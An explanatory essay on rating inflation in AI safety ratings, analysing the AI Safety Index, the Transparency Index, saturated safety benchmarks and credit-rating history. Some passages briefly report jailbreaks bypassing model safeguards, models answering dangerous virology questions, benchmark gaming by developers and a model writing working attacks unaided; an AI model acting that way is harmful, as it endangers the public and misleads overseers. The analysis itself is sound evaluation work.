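# Rating inflation in trust and safety ratings for AI systems

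## What is rating inflation, and what is lost when it happens?

Rating inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in the quality of what is being rated. Researchers have studied it mostly in credit ratings, school and university grades, staff appraisals and the star ratings of online marketplaces. In several of these fields, ratings rose until nearly all of them were close to the top of the scale. Companies, non-profit groups and government institutes now also rate AI systems and their developers for safety and trustworthiness. It is unclear whether these ratings are rising in the same way, and some have stayed low.

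Every rating involves three parties. The rater gives a mark to the rated party, which may be a company that wants to borrow, a student, a driver or an AI developer. The user relies on the mark to make a decision, usually because checking each case directly would cost too much. For example, a hospital that wants an AI system to summarise patient notes has no safety laboratory, so it may use a rating to rule out some systems, choose between the rest, or decide how closely staff should check the output.

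Banks use ratings more mechanically. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) explains that a borrower's estimated probability of default (failure to repay) helps determine whether a bank lends, what it charges and how much capital it holds against losses. The first Basel accord, an international standard for banks, set a flat eight per cent capital requirement for corporate loans, regardless of the borrower's credit risk. A user who sees the same rating on every case likewise has to treat them all alike or look for some other clue, which may be a bad one. *Assessments in Education* (2022), a review of research on grading, describes a model by Schwager in which employers who learn too little from grades rely on social class instead, which disadvantages able people from poorer backgrounds.

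### Inflation, compression and discrimination

Complaints about inflated ratings tend to conflate a rising average, compression and a loss of discrimination, though any of these can happen without the others. Compression means that ratings bunch into a few grades, usually the top ones. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a rating separates cases that later turn out well from those that turn out badly.

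Suppose a rater at first gives most AI systems one of the lowest two of five grades, and some years later spreads them evenly over all five. The average has risen, but the grades are less compressed than before, and if the systems really did become safer, the rise isn't inflation. A second rater once used the whole scale and now gives almost every system a three, so the grades are compressed without the average having risen. A third keeps the same share of systems in each grade every year, but goes on testing for rude answers after the main danger has become software agents that delete files. The average and spread don't change, but the grades become worse at distinguishing safer systems from less safe ones.

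Inflation can also leave discrimination intact, at least for a while. If every mark moves up one step and nobody hits the top of the scale, the order survives, and a user who knows about the shift can correct for it. But the meaning of each grade has changed. Tasche treats this separately as calibration, which is whether the default rate in a grade matches the rate the grade is supposed to stand for. Figures from S&P Global Ratings, a large credit rating agency, illustrate the difference. Of the companies it rated AAA, its highest grade, 0.34% defaulted within five years. The figure is 3.49% for AAA structured finance, meaning securities built from pools of loans, including the mortgage securities whose top ratings failed in 2008. The ratings did discriminate in both markets, since lower grades have generally defaulted more often than higher ones, but an AAA rating in structured finance went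 with about ten times the risk of an AAA company rating.

Prices can rise indefinitely, but grades have a maximum, so as grades rise, good and excellent cases end up with the same one. Critics make this complaint about universities such as Harvard, where A has become the usual grade. A 2001 column from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, adds that real improvement has the same effect. If more students truly earn an A, the A no longer shows which of them did the best work.

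### A worked example

A rater who grades 100 AI systems on a five-grade scale, putting 20 in each grade, conveys at most about 2.32 bits of information per rating. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of two equally likely grades takes one bit, one of four takes two, and one of five takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32. This limit can be calculated before anyone looks at how the systems turned out.

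Now let the spread be 80, 15, 3, 1 and 1. A user who simply guesses "top grade" will be right four times in five, so learning the actual grade seldom settles much. The formula multiplies each grade's share, *p*, by the surprise of seeing that grade, log₂(1/*p*), and adds up the results:

0.80 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.03 × 5.06 + 2 × (0.01 × 6.64) = 0.95 bits

These numbers are upper limits because they depend only on how many systems get each grade. A rater who assigned grades at random, 20 systems to each, would also reach 2.32 bits, but the user would learn nothing about safety. Measuring how well the grades separate safer systems from less safe ones requires data on outcomes. In the invented figures below, 20 of the 100 systems have a serious failure within a year, and the lenient rater gives the top grade to every system that the careful rater placed in grades 1 to 4.

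| Failures in each grade | Careful rater | Grades from a hat | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 (best) | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| Grade 2 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 15 |
| Grade 3 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Grade 4 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Grade 5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Ceiling on information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Information about failure | 0.17 bits | 0 bits | 0.11 bits |
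| Chance that a failing system has the worse grade | 81% | 50% | 70% |

In this example, a hospital that buys only top-graded systems faces no risk of failure if it follows the careful rater, and a one-in-eight risk if it follows the lenient one. If it uses the lenient rater's grades, the hospital also can't distinguish the group of 20 systems with no failures from the group of 20 with six, because both groups get the top grade.

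The last row is the area under the curve, a standard measure that Tasche describes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen system that failed had a worse grade than a randomly chosen system that did not, counting ties as half. Grading at random would give 50%. The figures in the row above look small because, with a 20% failure rate, the uncertainty about whether a given system will fail is only 0.72 bits to begin with. The careful rater removes 23% of that uncertainty and the lenient rater removes 16%.

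Ratings can be accurate even when most systems receive the top grade. If a rater gave grade 1 to exactly the 80 systems that went on to run safely and grade 2 to the 20 that failed, the scale would look badly compressed, but the grades would perfectly separate the safe systems from the failures.

Credit raters publish such measurements. S&P Global Ratings reports a Gini ratio of 86.2% for its one-year American corporate ratings in 2024, where zero means random ordering and 100% means perfect ordering. By Tasche's conversion, that equals about 93% on the scale in the last row of the table. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports that 130 companies worldwide had a rating at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year, and that 97 of them were in the lowest category, where accurate ratings would place them.

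### Telling inflation from improvement

When average ratings rise, the rated parties will say they improved and critics will say the raters became less strict, and often both are partly right. *Assessments in Education* cites a study of rising grades at Clemson University in South Carolina between 1982 and 2001. About a quarter of the rise came from students choosing subjects with more generous grading, and another quarter came from better students. The remaining rise, almost half of the total, had neither explanation, which points to leniency, a rater's tendency to give higher marks than the evidence supports.

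The most direct check is to compare outcomes within the same grade over time. If 1% of top-grade cases failed ten years ago and 3% fail now, the grade has become easier to get. The second Basel accord requires banks to make a similar comparison, between actual defaults in each grade and the defaults they forecast. The method assumes that the world has not changed, or that the analyst can correct for the change, since a recession will raise defaults in every grade however strict the rater is. It also requires enough failures to count, and failures that do not all have the same cause. Tasche gives the example of a bank that forecasts a 1% default rate for 1,000 borrowers and sees 19 default. If defaults are independent, the probability of at least 19 is 0.7%, and the forecast was almost certainly too low. With even a modest correlation between borrowers, the probability rises to 11.1%, and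 the 19 defaults might be bad luck.

Another approach is to compare ratings with a second measure of the same cases. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where the share of workers with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private score that it showed to nobody. Average private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. To cover all six years, the researchers trained a model to predict stars from the written comments in early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more positive, but much more slowly than the stars had risen, and the researchers attributed more than half of the rise in stars to inflation.

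This assumes that the second measure does not inflate, or at least inflates more slowly than the first. If the written comments were inflating too, Filippas and colleagues have understated the problem. Private scores started to rise as soon as the platform began to show them, in batches, to future employers.

The second measure must also cover the same sort of people. In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues describe an English university that gave new students the same mathematics test in 1991 and 2001. Judged by that test, a fail at A level, the British school-leaving exam, in 1991 was equivalent to a B in 2001. But only students with a weak background took the test in 1991, while everyone on the mathematical courses took it in 2001. A second measure can also show that a suspicion of inflation is unfounded. Critics alleged grade inflation when the state of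 Georgia began to offer free college tuition to students with a B average, but the Economic Policy Institute column cites a study in which the state's black students with B averages scored higher than before on the SAT, a national admissions test.

The remaining method is to re-mark old cases by today's standard. Jones and colleagues took 66 A-level mathematics scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, retyped the questions and had one person copy out all the answers, so that typeface and handwriting wouldn't reveal the date. Twenty doctoral students in mathematics then compared 5,000 pairs of answers in total, choosing the better mathematician each time. People judge more consistently when they compare two things than when they compare one with a written standard. Scripts graded B in 1996 or 2012 were judged equal to scripts graded E in the 1960s. There was no sign of decline after 1996, although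 many press reports had claimed one.

Re-marking needs an archive, and the one here was thin, with nothing from the 1970s or 1980s. It also assumes that today's judges are entitled to apply today's values to people who trained to meet different ones. Re-marking is more practical for AI, because a rater can run the current tests on an old model if the developer has kept it, whereas nobody can call back a candidate from 1964.

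That advantage matters because comparing outcomes is weak for the harms that people most want a safety rating to prevent. It works tolerably for common faults, which turn up in any large sample, but catastrophes are rare, so a clean record proves less than it seems to. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) show that if none of 800 borrowers defaults, the true default rate could still be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, if 100 AI systems go a year without a failure, their true failure rate could still be nearly 3%, and it would take about 30,000 systems without a failure to lower that bound to one in 10,000. The bound is higher when failures are correlated. For the 300 borrowers in the lowest grade, it rises from 0.99% to 2.78% once defaults can cluster, and AI products built on the same underlying model seem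 likely to fail in clusters.

Credit raters know what a default is and have decades of records of them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that research on keeping AI systems in line with human values has no comparable base rates, no well-defined list of failure modes and no stable conditions. It is also unethical to test a system to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour may appear only in a few very specific situations, which makes it hard to sample. Some lesser problems may show up only in real use, after a rater has finished testing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

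Records of real incidents are growing, but they do not yet show how often systems with each grade fail. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 events involving AI agents, disclosed since 2022. They warn that the mix of outcomes reflects what they collected, not how risky agents are in use. Calculating a failure rate for each grade would also require a count of the agents that ran without trouble. Until such counts exist, one would expect to see no failures among the systems a strict rater gives its top grade and, for quite some time, none among those a lax rater does.

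### Safe enough, or safer than the others?

What a rise in ratings means also depends on what the rater compares each system with. An absolute rating judges whether a system is safe enough against a fixed standard, while a relative rating judges whether it is safer than other systems. Tasche shows the same choice in banking. A bank that turns scores into grades can hold constant either the default rate that each grade stands for or the share of sound borrowers in each grade. In a recession, a bank using the first method downgrades many borrowers. Under the second method, grades barely change, but the borrowers in each grade become more likely to default.

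If every system meets an absolute standard, every system gets the top mark without any leniency from the raters. If grades are relative and a fixed share of systems receives each one, the average grade cannot rise, but some systems always get the top grade, even in a year when nothing on the market is safe.

Some AI ratings combine absolute and relative grades. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that grades systems from Poor to Excellent by their percentage of unsafe responses. Excellent is absolute and requires that no more than 0.1% of responses be unsafe. The other four grades depend on how the system's percentage compares with that of a reference system. Half the reference's percentage or less is Very Good, roughly the same is Good, one and a half times or more is Fair, and three times or more is Poor. If 1.5% of a system's responses are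 unsafe and the reference's figure is 2%, the system is Good. With a safer reference, at 0.75%, the same system is Fair. If the reference gives unsafe responses 10% of the time, a system that does so 5% of the time is Very Good. That grade is accurate as a comparison but may not help a hospital decide whether the system is safe enough to use.

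## Who rates AI systems, and are their ratings rising?

Most of the ratings people quote about AI are unsolicited, meaning the rated company neither asked nor paid for them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates the companies' published plans for managing severe risks. University researchers award points for disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, rates AI products by how risky they are for children. AILuminate, the benchmark with five grades, is harder to classify because the consortium that runs it is part of the industry whose products it tests.

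Companies apply for certificates themselves, choose the auditor and pay for the audit, an arrangement economists call issuer-pays. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. Under both standards, customers see only passing results.

The raters also borrow from one another. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers graded companies' safety plans using SaferAI's list of indicators and much of its evidence. Four of the index's nine indicators for current harms were public benchmarks. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), also counted each company's result in the Transparency Index. Agreement between two of these ratings may therefore only reflect shared evidence, and a benchmark that is no longer informative can affect several of them.

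### From evidence to a letter grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a questionnaire to fill the gaps. They sort the material into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (the published plans), existential safety (preparations for keeping far more capable systems under control), governance, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in each domain, from A+ to F. Reviewers mostly grade the domains they know, and they decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, such as a lawsuit or a test result. They are instructed to grade companies against an absolute standard rather than rank them.

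The institute then turns the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-minus and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, averages the six domains with equal weight, and converts the result back into a letter.

The scores are a better guide to a trend than the letter grades, because the institute rounds each score down to a grade. Anthropic's 2.66 in July 2026 earned a C-plus (2.3), although it was much nearer to a B-minus (2.7). Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B-minus in each of the last three editions, and only Mistral would have failed in July 2026, instead of three companies. OpenAI dropped from C-plus to C in that edition because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

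Reviewers volunteer their time, and the Future of Life Institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies. The institute also campaigns on AI, and one indicator records whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Any bias in its grades is more likely to be towards severity than leniency.

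The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. A hospital could use the scores to ask a supplier hard questions, but not to choose between two of that supplier's products.

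### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index*. The scores for the second come from the July 2025 edition, and those for the third from the December 2025 edition. The averages below are simple means of the published company scores.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Best grade | Companies failing | Average, all companies | Average, original six |
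|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | C (2.13) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 34 | 6 | C+ (2.64) | 2 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | 0 | 1.56 | 1.74 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ (2.66) | 3 | 1.27 | 1.63 |

On average, scores across all companies in the index have barely changed in 19 months. But each new edition added a company (DeepSeek, then Alibaba Cloud, then Mistral), and all three had low scores in July 2026. The six companies rated from the start (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI) gained an average of half a grade point in a year, then lost some of it.

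Much of that gain came from published safety frameworks. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the original six companies' average in that category rose from 0.74 to 1.94, which accounts for about two-fifths of their overall rise. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework when the first edition came out, and Meta and xAI had joined them a year later. The higher scores reflect a real change in what the companies had published, so they aren't inflation. But they don't show that anyone became safer, and over the same year the six companies' average for current harms, which the institute describes as covering outcomes rather than commitments, fell from 1.78 to 1.53.

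In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) attributed much of the decline in current harms scores to incidents involving ChatGPT. Those incidents can't be the main reason for the fall since 2024, because OpenAI's score in the domain was slightly higher than in the first edition, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai each lost 0.4 points or more. The indicators also changed over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the fall reflects worse outcomes.

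The same problem affects the whole series, especially its first step. The best score rose from 2.13 to 2.64 as the institute cut its indicators from 42 to 34. In the first edition, companies that ignored the questionnaire also lost one grade step in one domain, but this lowers an overall score by only about 0.05. Later editions are easier to compare. In December 2025 the institute kept 32 of the 34 indicators, replaced two one-off tests of resistance to attack with a set of continuing benchmarks, and added three indicators on voluntary pledges. In July 2026 it kept all 35 and added two, on serious incidents and on military use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for current harms rose, even though both additions seemed likely to lower grades.

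The panel has changed as well. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on it every time. If four reviewers graded every domain and the institute replaced one of them with someone a full letter grade more lenient, every company's score would rise by 0.25. That is more than the average score of the original six companies changed in either of the last two editions.

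Companies can also affect their scores by deciding whether to cooperate. Meta answered the questionnaire for July 2026 after skipping the previous one, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI stopped answering, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Answering is only one of ten indicators in one domain, but the answers may also help companies earn credit on other indicators. Other changes may also have affected the scores. Meta published a more detailed framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

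DeepSeek's score swung from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 that December, then back down to 0.47 the following July. The December edition was the first to give reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation, which may have raised Chinese companies' scores, but the next edition kept the summary and DeepSeek's score still fell. The company probably did not become much safer and then much less safe within a year, since it had no published safety framework at any point.

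The index's best grade is a C-plus and three of the nine companies failed, so it is not inflated in the way that university grades are. Its grades are also well spread out. By the formula in the worked example, the July 2026 grades can carry up to 2.2 bits of information per company, more than double the 0.95 bits of the lenient rater in that example.

It is harder to rule out that reviewers are being lenient by holding scores steady while companies weaken their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Yet the average score of the top three companies fell only from 2.35 to 2.32. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C-plus to B-minus, although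 one reviewer wrote that its retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

That grade is defensible. Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of all, with outside reviews of its risk reports, and the panel may have thought this outweighed the lost promise. But the Future of Life Institute also describes how much more dangerous the models had become. Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. If the standard is whether precautions are adequate to the risk, the same precautions deserve a lower grade each year, and a steady C-plus might reflect some leniency. A steady grade looks about right if the standard is what a company does, regardless of what it is building. The institute's definition of an absolute standard allows either reading, and outsiders can't tell which one the reviewers use because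 their individual grades are confidential.

### A transparency index with new criteria

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method to rate developers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that people can build other products on. It checks each developer against 100 indicators and gives a score out of 100. Each indicator covers a specific disclosure, such as how much energy the company used in training or whether it protects whistleblowers. People who want to judge safety need many of the same facts, but the index is not a safety rating, because a company can score well by being open about weak safety practices.

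The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to just under 41 in December 2025. The 100 indicators were the same in 2023 and 2024, but the researchers changed how they collected evidence. For 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while for 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and 14 did. In those reports, companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. So although the rise looks like rapid inflation, the scorecard had led companies to become more open, at least on paper.

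A company can also raise its score without changing much else. Some of the new disclosures only clarified that a company did not do something, such as employ people to create training data. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the process, and that companies that write their own reports score higher. Scores on an index like this can therefore rise as companies get better at reporting.

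The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that future versions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describes the revision as raising the bar so that disclosures would be useful. For example, a company could once earn points by describing what its model can do, but now it has to state which abilities it specifically trained for in the final stages. New groups of indicators cover how companies acquire data, who uses the models and what companies monitor after release. This is close to rescaling, which means raising the requirements for each grade so that nothing is left at the top of the scale.

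Tougher criteria may not account for the whole 17-point fall, because three other things changed at the same time. The researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three fell below the average. Some companies stopped cooperating, so the researchers had to collect information on six of the 13 themselves. Some companies also disclosed less than before. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

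The losses also varied widely. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Tougher criteria could lower some companies' scores more than others', but a range that wide suggests that the companies' own behaviour mattered too. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would help to separate the two effects.

High scores were still possible after the revision. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Three companies averaged 78, seven averaged 36 and three averaged 15. The scores differ widely between companies, but it is unknown whether they predict later harm. If other companies copy IBM, the researchers will have to revise the criteria again.

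### Which safety benchmarks are saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It becomes saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum. This compresses scores at the top of the scale, and it can happen without any leniency in the scoring.

The appendix to the July 2026 AI Safety Index has results for eight models on four benchmarks, all collected in May 2026. Meta's model is missing because no results were available. Higher scores are better on the first three benchmarks, where the maximum is 1, but lower scores are better on the last, a collection from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit.

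| Developer and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) | Developer's overall AI Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | D- |
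| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | F |
| Mistral, Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, is the closest to saturation. It combines five older tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, avoids social bias and still answers harmless questions. Three of the eight models scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Scores on some of the five tests are even closer to the maximum. On SimpleSafetyTests, three models had a perfect score and two more had 0.98, and on a set of hostile prompts from Anthropic, no model scored below 0.89. Mistral scored 0.67 overall, so the benchmark can still identify a weak model, but it is no longer much use for choosing among the best.

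A small difference between high scores can matter to a buyer, since a model that fails 2% of the time is half as likely to fail as one that fails 4% of the time. However, older AI models judge the answers in four of the five tests in HELM Safety. Once real failures become rare, the judges' mistakes may be just as common, and a gap of 0.02 may reflect those mistakes more than any difference between the models.

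Averages can also hide problems. Google DeepMind's model scored zero on the test of social bias, which looks more like a technical fault than a real result. Its published average of 0.87 matches the mean of the other four tests, so it apparently excludes the zero. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70.

AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies. Two models score above 0.9, but scores range from 0.40 to 0.94, so the benchmark is not saturated yet. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other qualities, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.57 and 0.62. No model is near the maximum, so a rater could report modest scores like these for years without being accused of inflation, but the scores are so close together that they barely distinguish the models.

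The CAIS collection leaves models the most room to improve. It includes attempts to trick AI agents into harmful actions, pressure on models to lie, and requests for expert help with dangerous virology. CAIS chose tests on which models don't automatically improve as they become more capable. This guards against safetywashing, or passing off a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. On the virology test, where 100 is the worst score, five of the eight models scored 98 or higher, which implies that they answered almost every question that experts thought they should refuse.

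Alibaba Cloud's model was one of those five, with 99.5, and it also had the best HELM Safety score, 0.98. Both results can be right because HELM Safety doesn't test expert virology, but a buyer who saw only the 0.98 would badly misjudge what the model refuses to do. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai led one benchmark each, but both received an overall company grade of D-minus because neither had published a safety framework and reviewers found little evidence of how they assess risks. Reviewers for the July 2026 edition compared passing such benchmarks to basic functionality, and a reviewer on the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 panel warned that the tests are narrow and that developers sometimes game them.

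AILuminate grades have also been fairly high. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models received Very Good or Good, the second and third of its five grades, under normal use. When testers used adversarial prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get around the models' safeguards, safety performance fell for every model they tested. The bunching of grades therefore depends partly on how difficult the tests are. It also depends on the reference system, because if MLCommons keeps an old one while the whole industry improves, more systems will move up to Very Good.

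Developers also distort ratings by choosing which results to publish. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, while reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse. A public table made only from developers' announcements would probably show better results than one made by outsiders who test every developer.

### What does a pass tell a customer?

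A pass-or-fail certificate puts every holder at the top of the scale. By the formula used earlier, it can carry at most one bit of information, and only if half of the applicants pass. If 95% pass, the limit is 0.29 bits. Customers usually learn less, because they can't tell whether a company without a certificate failed, never applied or is still preparing.

The number of certificates is a poor measure of inflation because it can grow every year as more companies apply, with no change in the standard. The share of applicants that auditors refuse is more useful but still ambiguous. A low refusal rate may mean that auditors are lenient, or that companies fix their problems before the final decision, as a good standard should make them do. To tell the difference, a customer would need to know how many faults auditors found at the first visit, how serious those faults were, and whether certified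 companies later had fewer incidents.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, so the auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and kept records. A company can do all of this and still release a model that gives dangerous answers. In a survey that Stanford HAI reports, 36% of organisations said the standard had shaped their responsible AI practices, in the first year that it appeared among the answers. If customers start to treat the certificate as proof that a product is safe, they will be relying on it for something the auditor did not test.

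### How short the record is

So far, scores near the maximum appear mostly on a few public benchmarks, while the top scores in the two main indexes of companies are still well below the maximum. But there is very little history to judge from. The AI Safety Index has existed for 19 months, and the Transparency Index has had three editions, only two of which used the same indicators. On the online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the share of workers with perfect ratings rose by less than nine percentage points a year. A rise that slow would be undetectable in an index of nine companies whose panel and indicators keep changing.

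Some of the data for a better test already exists. Four reviewers have served on every panel of the AI Safety Index, and six companies have appeared in every edition. If the Future of Life Institute released those reviewers' grades with the names removed, outsiders could track how the same people graded the same companies over time. They could then rule out changes in the panel and the addition of new companies as causes of a rise in grades, though they still couldn't tell whether the companies had improved or the reviewers had become more lenient.

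## What happened when borrowers paid for their own credit ratings?

John Moody sold the first ratings of securities in 1909, in a printed volume for investors. No regulation referred to the ratings, but they contained new information, and *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that bond yields moved in response. Investors paid for ratings for about sixty years, until the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let one subscriber share a rating with everybody else. Almost the whole industry now uses this issuer-pays model, according to *Credit Ratings* (2024), a study of how ratings affect the way companies borrow.

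A borrower wants a high rating, and under issuer-pays it also chooses who gives the rating. To show that this raised ratings, a researcher has to know what ratings the same bonds would have received under the old arrangement. That was possible for a few years in the early 1970s.

### S&P changes its fees in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment arrangements. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in the quality of bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain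 why S&P's caught up with Moody's.

S&P's ratings rose only slightly, by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. That saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974, or about $222,000 in 2010 money. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

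The comparison can't show whether both agencies were too generous after 1974 or S&P was too harsh before, when it knew less about the borrowers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for the second explanation. A borrower is more likely to share nonpublic information with an agency it has a contract with. In this study, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and these agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

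Both accounts could be true, since an agency that knows more can rank borrowers better and still raise a good customer's rating a little. The role of fees is harder to explain with the information account, because better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it isn't obvious why it would raise them only where there was more money or more pressure. One possible explanation is that S&P used to give borrowers lower ratings when it could not see their books.

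That defence is weaker for a later change at Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* that after the company sold shares to the public in 2000, its ratings became more favourable than S&P's, especially for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. Both agencies already charged issuers, so shareholder pressure for revenue was the more likely cause.

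Another advantage of issuer-pays is that the public gets to see the ratings. *Credit Ratings* notes that agencies began to distribute them for free only once issuers were paying. If investors have to pay, each would rather wait and copy what the others have learned, and the market for ratings can collapse. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) conclude in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that even biased ratings may be better than none. Under issuer-pays, S&P has still ranked ordinary American companies accurately by their risk of default.

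### The growth of the AAA slice

Most of the ratings that failed in 2008 were of a different kind of security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO pools loans, bonds or mortgage securities and sells slices of the income to investors. Losses fall on the bottom slice first, so the top slice can be much safer than the assets in the pool. The rating agency judges how large the top slice can be, which matters greatly to the bank arranging the CDO because investors accept a lower return on anything rated AAA.

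An agency first simulated the pool thousands of times to see how often losses reached each level. It then found the level that losses should exceed no more often than an AAA security is allowed to default. For Fitch, the third large agency, the limit was a 0.08% chance over seven years. If the loss level is 30% of the pool, the other 70% can be rated AAA, because the lower-ranked 30% must be wiped out before the AAA portion loses anything.

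In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the agency's model supported rating 63.4% of a deal AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%, which made the AAA slice about a fifth larger than the model implied. The agency adjusted the slice upwards in 84% of deals.

The agency added the most to the AAA slices of the weakest deals. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the smallest AAA slices, it supported 42.6% on average, and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the fifth where the model supported the largest slices, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, AAA slices were similar in size whatever was in the pool, and investors could learn much less from that size than they could have from the model.

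Rating agencies say that a committee decides the rating and that a model can't capture everything. They cite the manager's experience, insurance, and lines of credit that a deal can draw on. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the adjustments. They also found that agencies later downgraded deals with larger adjustments more than the rest. This held when the researchers allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the committees had known something useful that the model missed, those deals should have held up at least as well as the others. Some unmeasured feature of the deals could still explain the adjustments, but it would have to be one that made the securities worse.

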